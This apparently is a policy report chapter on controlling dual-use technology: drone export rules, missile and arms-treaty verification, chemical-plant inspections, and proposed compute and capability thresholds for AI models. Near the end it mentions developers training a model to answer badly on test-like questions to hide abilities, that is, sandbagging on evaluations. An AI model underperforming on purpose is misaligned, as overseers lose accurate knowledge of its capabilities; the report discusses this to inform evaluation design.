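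The effect on infrared cameras, which let drone operators see at night, was large. According to an analysis of Chinese customs data by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, reported in DroneXL (2025), the volume of infrared devices that China exported fell by 30% from September 2024 to April 2025, while their total value rose by nearly 50%. The average price therefore slightly more than doubled (1.5 / 0.7 ≈ 2.1). The article also mentions a tripling, which these totals don't support. The figures cover all customers, so some of the lost exports would have gone to fire brigades and hunters.

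Buyers had similar experiences. A French customer told reporters that Chinese suppliers of thermal cameras had doubled their prices "because they are taking on more risk", which suggests part of the increase paid for evading the controls. The Asia Business Daily's *Drone Parts Prices Double* reports that a Turkish manufacturer had to rely on expensive and unreliable shippers, one of which raised its air freight quote from $2,000 to $3,500 in a month. Industry officials said small component exporters found licences especially hard to get, so the rules may have hurt hobby suppliers more than large firms with regular customers.

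The controls affected the two armies unequally. RUSI (2025) reports that controls on supplies to Ukraine tightened while the flow of parts to Russia grew. China's foreign ministry says it takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports and opposes the military use of civilian drones. Whatever the intention, a licence requirement lets officials favour one side without changing the published rule, so outsiders can't detect the favouritism by reading the rule.

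### Three hours in Beijing and Washington

China revised its rules again on 19 October 2026, effective 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes tighter controls on riskier items and simpler procedures for products now common in civilian work. A drone that can fly out of sight for three hours or more needs an export licence. The exporter only has to register the details before each shipment if the drone stays up between 30 minutes and three hours and meets the same gust test as Wassenaar's.

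*公告2026年第49号* (Announcement No. 49, 2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, sets the limits on parts. Aircraft engines designed for drones need a licence if they produce more than 16 kW continuously, and jet engines if they produce at least 400 newtons of thrust. The engine of the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian long-range attack drone, produces about 37 kW. Electric motors need a licence only if they meet several conditions at once, including a power of at least 3 kW and a rated speed of no more than 3,000 revolutions per minute. These conditions cover the slow, powerful motors that turn the big propellers of heavy drones, but not FPV motors, which are much smaller and spin many times faster.

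The control on autopilots could reach further because it sets no performance threshold and covers any autopilot "specially designed" for unmanned aircraft. If Chinese officials apply it to the cheap circuit boards that stabilize racing drones, it will affect nearly every attack drone built from Chinese parts. Otherwise, it will mostly affect larger aircraft. Exporters can't tell from the announcement which reading applies, a common problem with controls that depend on what a product was designed for.

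The announcement sensibly guards against products built to fall just below a limit by also requiring exporters to declare the specifications of goods that come close to the listed figures, or that match them but have a different use. Customs officers who doubt a declaration can hold the shipment until they have an answer. The rules had applied for less than three weeks by 5 December, so there are no trade figures yet to show their effect.

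The United States had already set its own endurance threshold at three hours in August 2026. It also dropped the gust test, which according to DLA Piper (2026) had caught many widely available commercial drones. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that most drones with less than three hours' endurance can now be exported to most countries without a licence, unless they carry certain advanced cameras, radars or other sensors. But the rule also put many less capable drones on the control list for the first time if they can fly beyond the operator's sight. Their exporters must now check for military customers in countries such as China and Venezuela.

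### Slowing an army and slowing a small group

Higher prices and delays burden an army more than a small group. Suppose, with invented prices, that a thermal camera goes from $500 to $1,000. A group that wants 20 of them would need another $10,000, while an army that wants 500,000 would need another $250 million. The army also needs a steady supply, so a month's delay can leave units without drones, while a group planning one attack can wait.

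But an army can build its own industry. Ukraine imported nearly 90% of its foreign drone parts directly from China at the beginning of 2024, but only 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). The real fall in dependence is smaller, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Still, the founder of the drone maker Vyriy said 70% to 80% of its components now came from Ukraine, whereas three years earlier nearly 90% had come from China.

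The remaining Chinese parts are expensive to replace. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian weapons maker, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by about as much. Ukrainian companies have to import the cells for the batteries they assemble, the magnets for their motors, and the sensors and lenses for their thermal cameras. Many of these lenses contain germanium, which China has in abundance. China's controls have therefore delayed Ukrainian production and raised its costs without stopping it. They have also given Ukraine a reason to develop suppliers that make future controls less effective.

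A small group can't build a sensor factory, but it can buy finished drones one at a time, second-hand if necessary. Police are more likely to catch it when it looks for explosives, sends money abroad or uses a supplier already under investigation than when it buys a drone. Islamic State's purchases, which Rassler studied, went through a network of 16 suppliers, and a network of that size contains many people who might talk or leave records.

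### Limits on buying foreign drones

Some governments restrict the drones their own citizens and agencies buy. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important components, but owners could keep flying the drones they already had. Baker McKenzie describes the trade measures of August 2026 as an attempt to increase US drone exports and encourage companies to make more drones in the United States.

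These limits address spying and dependence on China. They do almost nothing to stop conversion, because an American camera drone can carry a grenade as well as a Chinese one. In the long run they may make conversion harder to control, since each new national industry is another source of parts. They are also hard to maintain in wartime. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that the EU waived procurement rules that restricted Ukraine's use of Chinese components.

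### Large drones under a rule for missiles

The MTCR did not cover the small drones that transformed the war in Ukraine, but it strictly controlled large ones. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 1,000 km, so it belongs in Category I with ballistic missiles. Yet it takes off from a runway, fires its weapons and returns, much like the fighter-bombers the regime exempts. The United States refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones of this size, and both countries bought armed drones from China.

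*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that on 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, those with a top speed below 800 km/h, as Category II. The change applied to the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, but left faster cruise missiles under the old rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security then replaced the presumption of denial for such drones with case-by-case review. Officials argued that Chinese drones were spreading anyway, and that the old standards favoured suppliers outside the regime and left America's partners with inferior equipment.

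Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, objected that the decision would let other countries ignore the restraints too. She also doubted that it would win many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Her doubt about sales has held up fairly well. That November the administration proposed to sell the Emirates 18 Reapers for nearly $3 billion, but talks on the wider arms package stalled a year later.

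In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further than the earlier speed-based rule and began to review all drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The same report said the United States had not supplied large drones to Ukraine for fear that Russia or others would capture the technology. Reclassification removed one obstacle to a sale, but officials could still refuse for other reasons.

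Tom Karako defends the new policy in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025). He says that drones are aircraft and that the 2020 change went only halfway. He argues that the reform doesn't leave exports unrestricted, because fighter exports already carry conditions on human rights and technology protection. His colleague Kari Bingen adds that China, Turkey and Iran now lead the trade in armed drones.

Karako's comparison is convincing for the Reaper but much less so for a drone that doesn't return. The Geran flies at under 200 km/h and destroys itself on impact, which makes it a slow cruise missile. Its warhead is too light for Category I, but a heavier version would have qualified for the more lenient treatment of 2020 simply because it is slow. A better test for separating the two would be whether the aircraft is designed to return, though a buyer could still load a reusable drone with explosives and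 crash it.

The warning about other suppliers is hard to confirm. In 2023 Turkey, an MTCR member, agreed to sell Saudi Arabia its Akinci drone, which can carry well over 500 kg. Turkey may have felt freer to do so after the American decision of 2020, but it was already an ambitious exporter and had its own reasons to want the contract. American regulations also still use the MTCR threshold, even though the State Department no longer treats it as decisive for sales of military drones. The civilian drone rule of January 2026 and the rule of August 2026 both created easier export procedures, but both exclude any drone able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

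### Parts, defences and finished drones

Controls on finished small drones have achieved the least. The Wassenaar limits did not cover them, buyers got around the manufacturers' bans, and geofences stopped only users who left them switched on. Controls on parts had effects visible in trade data, but mainly where few countries make the part. Many workshops can make a drone's frame, but fewer can make thermal cameras, whose prices doubled within months. A drafter considering this approach first needs to know who makes the scarce part. For drones, that is usually China, so a Western government can't control the supply by itself.

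Defences have probably stopped more attacks than any export rule has. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, researchers at RUSI, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russian jamming was a major cause. Two years later they reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Pilot error and faulty parts caused some of those failures, but even if jamming caused only a fraction of them, its effect would exceed that of the 30% fall in infrared exports, which was spread over the whole world and affected only one component.

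Defenders have to keep spending as attackers adapt. Both armies responded to jamming with drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jammers can't affect, so defenders had to put up nets and find ways to shoot the drones down. Ukraine now sends small interceptor drones against Gerans. Powers cites a charity that supplies them for under $2,000 each, far less than a Geran or an air defence missile costs. An army can justify such spending along a front line that is attacked every day, but a city can't protect every school and power station from a group that may attack once. Against that threat, the control on explosives still matters more than any control on drones.

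## Checking that a civilian system has not been converted

Checking for conversion is more realistic for rockets, bombers and chemical plants than for camera drones, because they have fewer owners and bigger sites, and governments have decades of experience inspecting them.

Some weapons look different from their civilian counterparts, such as a battleship with heavy guns and a cargo ship, and satellites can often detect the difference without anyone's permission. Inspectors can also compare a site's activity with what its owner has declared, and look for unrecorded launches or batches of chemicals. Flight tests can reveal a missile. An unusual quantity can be a sign of conversion even when every item looks civilian, as when a waterworks holds seven years' supply of chlorine.

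The evidence needed to determine whether a civilian system has been converted often also exposes unrelated secrets. A government may therefore refuse an inspection even if it is keeping its promises.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two variables to explain why states accept inspections of some technologies and not others. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military version from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The harder they are to tell apart, the more information other states need to catch a violation.

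Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn about things they did not come to check. Inspectors at a nuclear fuel plant learn about a country's ability to build a bomb, but little about its tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could learn how the country builds its military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how the company makes power systems that its competitors want to copy.

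If a technology is deeply integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, satellites can't show what a factory is making, so other states want to inspect it from inside. But inspectors may see secrets whose loss would hurt the host more than the treaty helps it. Keeping them out of sensitive areas would protect those secrets but could also hide a violation. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of deep integration and indistinguishable uses the "dead zone" because they expect states to reject almost any agreement.

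| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Agreement is easiest (long-range missiles after 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or limit inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | States may accept intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel plants) | Agreement is least likely (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. They left out components such as microprocessors. Some technologies changed over time, so the list produced 29 episodes. They scored both variables as low or high in each episode, then looked at which agreements states had made or rejected and what had worried the negotiators. By their own ratings, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

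Technologies whose scores changed provide the best evidence. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans therefore wanted to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

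Civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for inspections there, because American officials expected to recognise an orbiting bomb. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

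Other scholars attribute the failure to worsening relations between the superpowers, and the earlier success with missiles to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such factors matter and claim only that technology has a separate effect. That effect is hard to isolate in the anti-satellite talks because the United States also had a military reason to keep such a weapon. Soviet satellites could help find and target American warships. A government that doesn't want a ban has a reason to emphasise how hard it would be to verify.

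Some of the ratings also look generous. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although there is little sign governments wanted one. Yet they treat the lack of a treaty on early firearms as neutral. They score military and civilian long-range rockets as easy to tell apart from 1970 to 2020, which fits American and Soviet missiles in silos better than some newer rockets. Barré and Maitre (2021) point out in *The HCoC and Space* that companies now build small space rockets in series, as armies build missiles, and that Iran has used a missile's mobile launcher for its Safir space rocket.

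The theory still helps drafters because it separates two problems with different remedies. Visible markings or better satellites make violations easier to detect, while limits on what inspectors may see or record protect secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest that states restrict behaviour instead of possession for such technologies, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

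### Making aircraft look different

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, limited heavy bombers. Some aircraft of the same types did other work, such as refuelling. An attached statement, reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II*, exempted these aircraft if they had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that they couldn't perform a heavy bomber's mission.

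The difference had to be "observable", meaning that the other side could see it with its own satellites, and "functionally related", meaning that it affected what the aircraft could do. Removing the bomb bay would count, but painting the tail white would not, because a crew could repaint it overnight. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft serving as tankers and promised to give them suitable differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

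The US Air Force also used a visible difference to identify weapons. It added a rounded fairing at the wing root of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could count them. The fairing didn't have to be necessary for launching missiles, because neither side had a reason to make an ordinary bomber look like a missile carrier. A marking that exempts an aircraft, however, has to be functional, or a cheating country could put it on a working bomber.

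### Surplus missiles that launch satellites

The superpowers also wanted to use old missiles to launch satellites. The START treaty of 1991 allowed this, but relabelling a missile as a space rocket was not enough to remove it from the treaty's count. Each side could have no more than five sites for such launches, with no more than 20 launchers across those sites, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The sites could not overlap with missile bases.

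This meant inspectors did not have to judge what a missile was for. They could follow it from the military stockpile to the launch site and count it until it flew. The method worked because both governments had already declared their missiles. It would be much harder to apply to a rocket that a private company had built to launch satellites, because that rocket would not have been counted under any treaty.

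### The dispute over American conversions

New START, which came into force in 2011, raised the problem of conversion again in a form that satellites could not settle. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the treaty's limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly return to service. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons.

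The United States converted much of its surplus instead of scrapping it. According to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*, the Air Force modified 41 B-52H bombers so that they couldn't deliver nuclear weapons. The Navy sealed four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, 56 in all. This left 20 tubes per submarine, or 280 in total, which was the goal the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2017.

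When the limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared a total of 800, exactly the maximum. Russia said it couldn't confirm that the conversions had made the 56 tubes and 41 bombers incapable of nuclear use. It also objected to four silos that the United States had left out as "training silos", a category the treaty didn't contain. Adding everything in dispute gives

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901,

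which is 101 over the limit.

The United States replied that its methods complied with the treaty because the converted launch tubes and bombers could not use nuclear weapons, and the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible. Russia worried that American technicians could undo the work, and satellite images can't show whether a component is missing inside a bomber or submarine. Both positions were reasonable, since equipment can be unusable today and still be repairable. The dispute was possible because the treaty didn't specify how long it must take to reverse a conversion.

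The two sides then lost the means to settle the dispute. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States cut back its cooperation in response. That December, the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian specialists, still listed the conversions as an issue Russia could pursue if both sides returned to the treaty. The commission thought each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads. The State Department (2025) reported that without Russia's notifications, the United States had lost a principal source of information on Russian conversions.

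New START expired on 5 February 2026 with the dispute unresolved. A few days earlier, *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) described a plan, required by Congress, to make 30 of the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again. The plan supports Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were reversible, but it doesn't show that the United States broke the treaty, which allowed reversible conversions. A drafter who wants conversion to last should specify how much time and work a reversal must take, and what inspectors may examine to check that this requirement is met.

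### Announcing launches in advance

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American submarine-launched missile heading for Moscow. Maitre (2023), in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, recounts that Russian forces went on alert and aides readied President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but Russia's foreign ministry hadn't passed the notice on to the right people.

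The Hague Code of Conduct asks its members to announce all launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. It began in 2002 with 93 states and now has 145. A notice can state the class of rocket, the launch area, the time window and the planned direction, and members post it on a restricted website run by Austria. According to the Code's text, reprinted by SIPRI, members should also describe their space launcher policies and launch sites each year, and report how many launchers of each class they flew.

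The Code is politically rather than legally binding. *The HCoC and Space* (Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau, 2022) quotes its principle that countries should not use space launcher programmes to conceal missile programmes. But the Code makes nobody responsible for checking this. Members may invite observers to their launch sites, as Norway did in 2004, Japan in 2005, and France in 2011 and 2022, but the host decides what the visitors see.

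Figures on compliance with the Hague Code of Conduct are scarce. Brockmann and Héau, in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, note that submission rates are not public. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, report that only about a third of members submitted annual declarations in 2005, but more than two-thirds did a few years later. They call the record of countries with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory" without giving a number. Much of the improvement came from countries without missiles, after a simplified form became available to them, and their declarations contain little information about conversion.

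Members also disagree about what to announce, because the Code doesn't define the launches it covers. Some leave out missiles with ranges under 500 km. Members also differ on whether to announce sounding rockets, although one caused the alarm in 1995. The Code doesn't cover cruise missiles, and it sets no deadline for giving notice.

The lack of a deadline became an issue in 2026. On 6 July a Chinese nuclear submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). China doesn't belong to the Code, but it told several countries beforehand, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice. Nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) reports that the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before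 the test and lacked detail.

On 11 August, the United States and 40 other governments called for notice "no less than 24 hours in advance" of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, in their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The governments want each notice to include the class of rocket, the time window, the launch area and the direction. They also want clear warnings for aircraft and ships, including in the area where the rocket is expected to come down. China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament rejected the statement as political and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it.

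The call would fill a gap in the Code, but all 41 governments already belong to the Code, and the statement is not binding. The statement also leaves out shorter-range ballistic missiles that are not launched from submarines.

Advance notice mainly reduces the risk that someone will mistake a peaceful launch for an attack. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) reports that commercial rockets and intercontinental missiles now regularly fly from the same sites within hours of each other. Notice is a much weaker check on conversion, because the launching government chooses what to call the rocket. Other countries can use radar to see whether the rocket flew in the announced direction and put anything into orbit. But they can't tell from a successful satellite launch whether engineers also plan to use the first stage in a missile.

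### Inside a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its general purpose criterion by sending inspectors into ordinary factories. They use the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, to focus mostly on the riskiest ones.

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. American reporting requirements (*15 C.F.R. § 712.9*) include last year's production, planned production for the next year, and advance notice of any import or export. The other schedules include chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

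| Chemical | Example of civilian use | Annual amount that triggers a declaration | Annual amount that allows inspection | Notice to the country | Maximum length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
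| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Solvents and many other products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies report to their own government, which sends the declarations to the Convention's standing body, the OPCW. The detail required depends on the risk. Operators of Schedule 2 plants report how much of each chemical they made, processed and consumed, while operators of sites that make unlisted chemicals generally give each site's total output as a broad range and don't have to name each product. Governments don't always file on time. In January 2023 the OPCW reminded all its members of the requirements (OPCW, 2023).

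At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors examine storage tanks, reaction vessels, pipes and waste treatment, and compare them with the declaration. They also check whether the quantities add up. Suppose a plant begins the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol and makes another 40. Its records show that it used 30 tonnes, sold 12 and had 1 left at the end:

5 + 40 − 30 − 12 − 1 = 2 tonnes unaccounted for.

The manager may be able to attribute the gap to a spill or a faulty gauge. If not, the inspectors have found an unexplained gap without having to catch anyone making a weapon.

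Inspectors can also take samples, though in practice they do so mainly on some visits to Schedule 2 plants. Plant staff usually draw the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then analyze it with a portable instrument that separates the mixture and compares each component with a library of known chemicals. They look above all for Schedule 1 chemicals that the plant has no reason to contain.

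A full analysis could reveal a company's recipe, so the software has a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the Convention. The company's government can ask for the information inspectors collect to be kept confidential, and sensitive documents can stay at the plant. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections while governments were negotiating the Convention. They regard the case as unusual because chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, but chemical weapons had only a small role in most armed forces. Inspections could therefore expose trade secrets but reveal little about other weapons.

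The blinded instrument partly answers the objection that inspections must reveal too much, because it lets inspectors check for particular chemicals without seeing everything in the sample. But it can recognise only chemicals in its library. An analysis set up to report only listed chemicals could have missed Novichok agents before 2020.

Visits to most plants are also rare. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industry visits a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years, although they visit Schedule 2 plants much more often. A plant with flexible equipment can switch products between visits, and two to five days' notice gives its owner time to clean up. Even thorough cleaning may leave traces, but inspectors at a plant that makes unlisted chemicals have only 24 hours and seldom take samples.

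The largest gap in routine inspections is undeclared sites. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin in its own compound before the Convention came into force, but even if it had been in force, routine inspectors would have had no reason to go there. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not. None did so in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would embarrass the accuser.

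Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 27 chemical weapons sites, then amended its declaration many times as inspectors found gaps. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the country might have more than 100 such sites.

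## Applying capability thresholds and design tests to AI models

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a definition of a chemical weapon. Governments have no comparable definition for AI models, so anyone drafting a rule must first decide which models it should cover. The MTCR offers two methods: a test of what the makers designed a product to do, and a threshold for what it can do.

### One model in three forms

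Suppose a company publishes the weights of model A, a general model that can write, program and describe pictures. Someone fine-tunes A on labelled photographs of tanks, missile launchers and army trucks to produce model B. A defence ministry builds system C by connecting the unmodified A to a military targeting database, so that officers can ask which enemy positions are within range of a battery.

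The MTCR's three terms range from sole purpose to mere suitability. The table shows whether each one covers the model as part of a system for choosing military targets.

| | "Specially designed" | "Designed or modified" | "Usable in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, general | No | No | Yes |
| Model B, fine-tuned on military vehicles | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| System C, model A plus a targeting database | Not the model | Only the connecting software | Yes |

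The term "specially designed" does not cover model A, because its developers had no targeting system in mind. Nor does it cover the model inside system C, whose weights are identical to A's. Model B is the only candidate, and even B might not qualify under a literal reading of the MTCR's "no other function or use". Fine-tuning usually preserves many of a model's other abilities, so B may still be able to write letters. Journalists and mine-clearance charities could also use it to identify vehicles in photographs.

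A "designed or modified" test covers model B whatever else it can do, because someone altered it to recognise military vehicles. The proof is in the training photographs and the developer's records, which an official may never see. The test would not cover a similar model with a civilian history, such as a version of A that a road agency fine-tuned to count trucks, even though that model could probably learn to pick out army trucks with little more work.

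The term adds little for system C because a competent programmer can quickly rewrite the software it covers, which links the model to the database. The MTCR's control on software for flying manned aircraft without a crew has more effect because such software is much harder to write. The scarce part of system C is the database, which armed forces already keep secret.

The term "usable in" covers all three models and nearly every other capable one, because almost any model that can read a table and answer questions could help an officer choose targets. The term is acceptable for rocket stages, but applying it to models would put schools and hospitals under the same licensing rule as armies.

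The American definition of "specially designed" wouldn't help much. If the targeting system is on a control list, the definition first covers model A as software for use in that system, then releases A because its developers had no particular product in mind. The developers of model B could get B released by planning from the start to sell to civilian customers as well, and keeping a record of that plan.

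### What could replace 500 kg and 300 km?

The Pentagon officials who chose the MTCR's figures started with a weapon and worked back to the rocket needed to deliver it. A drafter of AI rules can likewise start with a danger, such as a model that enables a novice to make a nerve agent, but finding something to measure is harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

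Most existing thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties. President Biden's order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report safety test results above 10²⁶. A rough formula for the number of operations is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

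where a token is a word or part of one. If model A has 400 billion weights and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵. Model A is therefore above the European line and below Biden's.

Compute is an input to a model, much as propellant is an input to a rocket. More propellant generally means more range, but a better engine gets more range from the same amount. The MTCR sets its threshold on range itself, and the equivalent for a model would be a threshold on direct measurements of what it enables people to do.

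Suppose 100 novices with the model and 100 with only a search engine attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills to making a nerve agent. If 40 succeed with the model and 10 without it, the model adds 30 percentage points. A rule could require a licence for any model that adds more than 20. But chance alone gives this result a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11,

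or 11 points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 41, so even a trial with 200 people wouldn't quite establish that the model is over the limit. An engineer can calculate a rocket's range far more precisely without launching it.

| | Training compute | Measured dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Goes out of date as training methods improve | Lasts as long as the danger does, though testers must replace tasks that leak |
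| Ease of measurement | Developers can calculate it before training starts | Needs trials after training, with separate ones for each danger |
| Evasion | Learn from a larger model, or work longer on each question | Hide abilities during the trial |
| Later fine-tuning | Hardly changes the figure | Can change the result, so someone has to repeat the trial |

Researchers disagree about which to use. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps. Some researchers defend compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The thresholds proposed for international agreements also vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a level of compute above which states would ban training altogether. These levels range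 from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. In the payload estimate behind the MTCR's 500 kg threshold, by contrast, the highest figure was little more than twice the lowest.

### How a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose that in January 2025 a model needed 10²⁶ operations to acquire some dangerous ability, and a government set its limit there. If the requirement falls by a factor f each year, then after t years a developer needs only

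10²⁶ ÷ fᵗ operations.

| Date | Needed if the requirement falls 3 times a year | Needed if it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| January 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| January 2028 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A tenth of the original compute is enough after about 25 months at the slower rate, and after less than seven months at the faster one. The faster rate may not last for years or apply to every ability, but even the slower one makes the limit badly outdated within a single term of office. A compute limit therefore goes out of date more like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys than like the MTCR's figures.

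Lowering the limit each year only partly solves the problem. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20 for every year that passes, so officials can't write a reliable schedule in advance. A lower limit also covers older models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and never had the dangerous ability. *The Closing Window* warns that if training eventually becomes possible on a single consumer graphics chip, governments would probably have to give up on controlling AI through compute.

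Someone also needs the authority to change the limit. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international arrangements and concluded that any agreement on AI would need technical experts able to keep up with rapid change. One of the five, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists. If an AI limit needed lowering every year under the same rule, any member could block the change each time.

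### Evasion and later training

Developers can trade training compute for compute during use, much as a missile can trade payload for range. A modestly trained model can use more computing time per question to work through more steps, or to produce many answers and keep the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold regimes counts the compute used to answer questions. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less compute.

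Fine-tuning hardly affects the total either. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If model B's developers used 0.1%, they added 3.6 × 10²² operations to A's 3.6 × 10²⁵, for a total of 3.604 × 10²⁵. No plausible threshold would fall between the two totals. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, by Scher, separately bans further training above 10²³ operations. The proposal would prohibit training model A, but if A already existed, the fine-tuning that produced B would be within the limit.

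A capability test deals with fine-tuning better, provided someone repeats it on the modified model. Retesting is realistic for a few large developers but not for everyone who downloads model A. Testers can also miss an ability the model has. A developer who wants a low score could train the model to answer badly on anything that resembles the test, or make little effort to get good answers out of it.

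The MTCR requires governments to calculate a rocket's greatest possible range. Testers of AI models could likewise look for a model's greatest capability by removing its safeguards, attaching the tools an attacker would use, fine-tuning it for the task and allowing plenty of computing time. For an open-weight model this is the only realistic test, because any user can make those changes. This kind of testing costs more, and it would put more models over the limit.

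The two measures work better together. *Beyond Training* recommends compute only as a first screen for models that might be highly capable, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests thresholds that combine compute with test results. A rough screen is good enough to decide who must run tests, because a mistake wastes some of a developer's money and time. In 2025 the United States proposed using compute as a basis for refusing export licences, but a rough screen is a much weaker basis for that decision.

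### The American control on model weights

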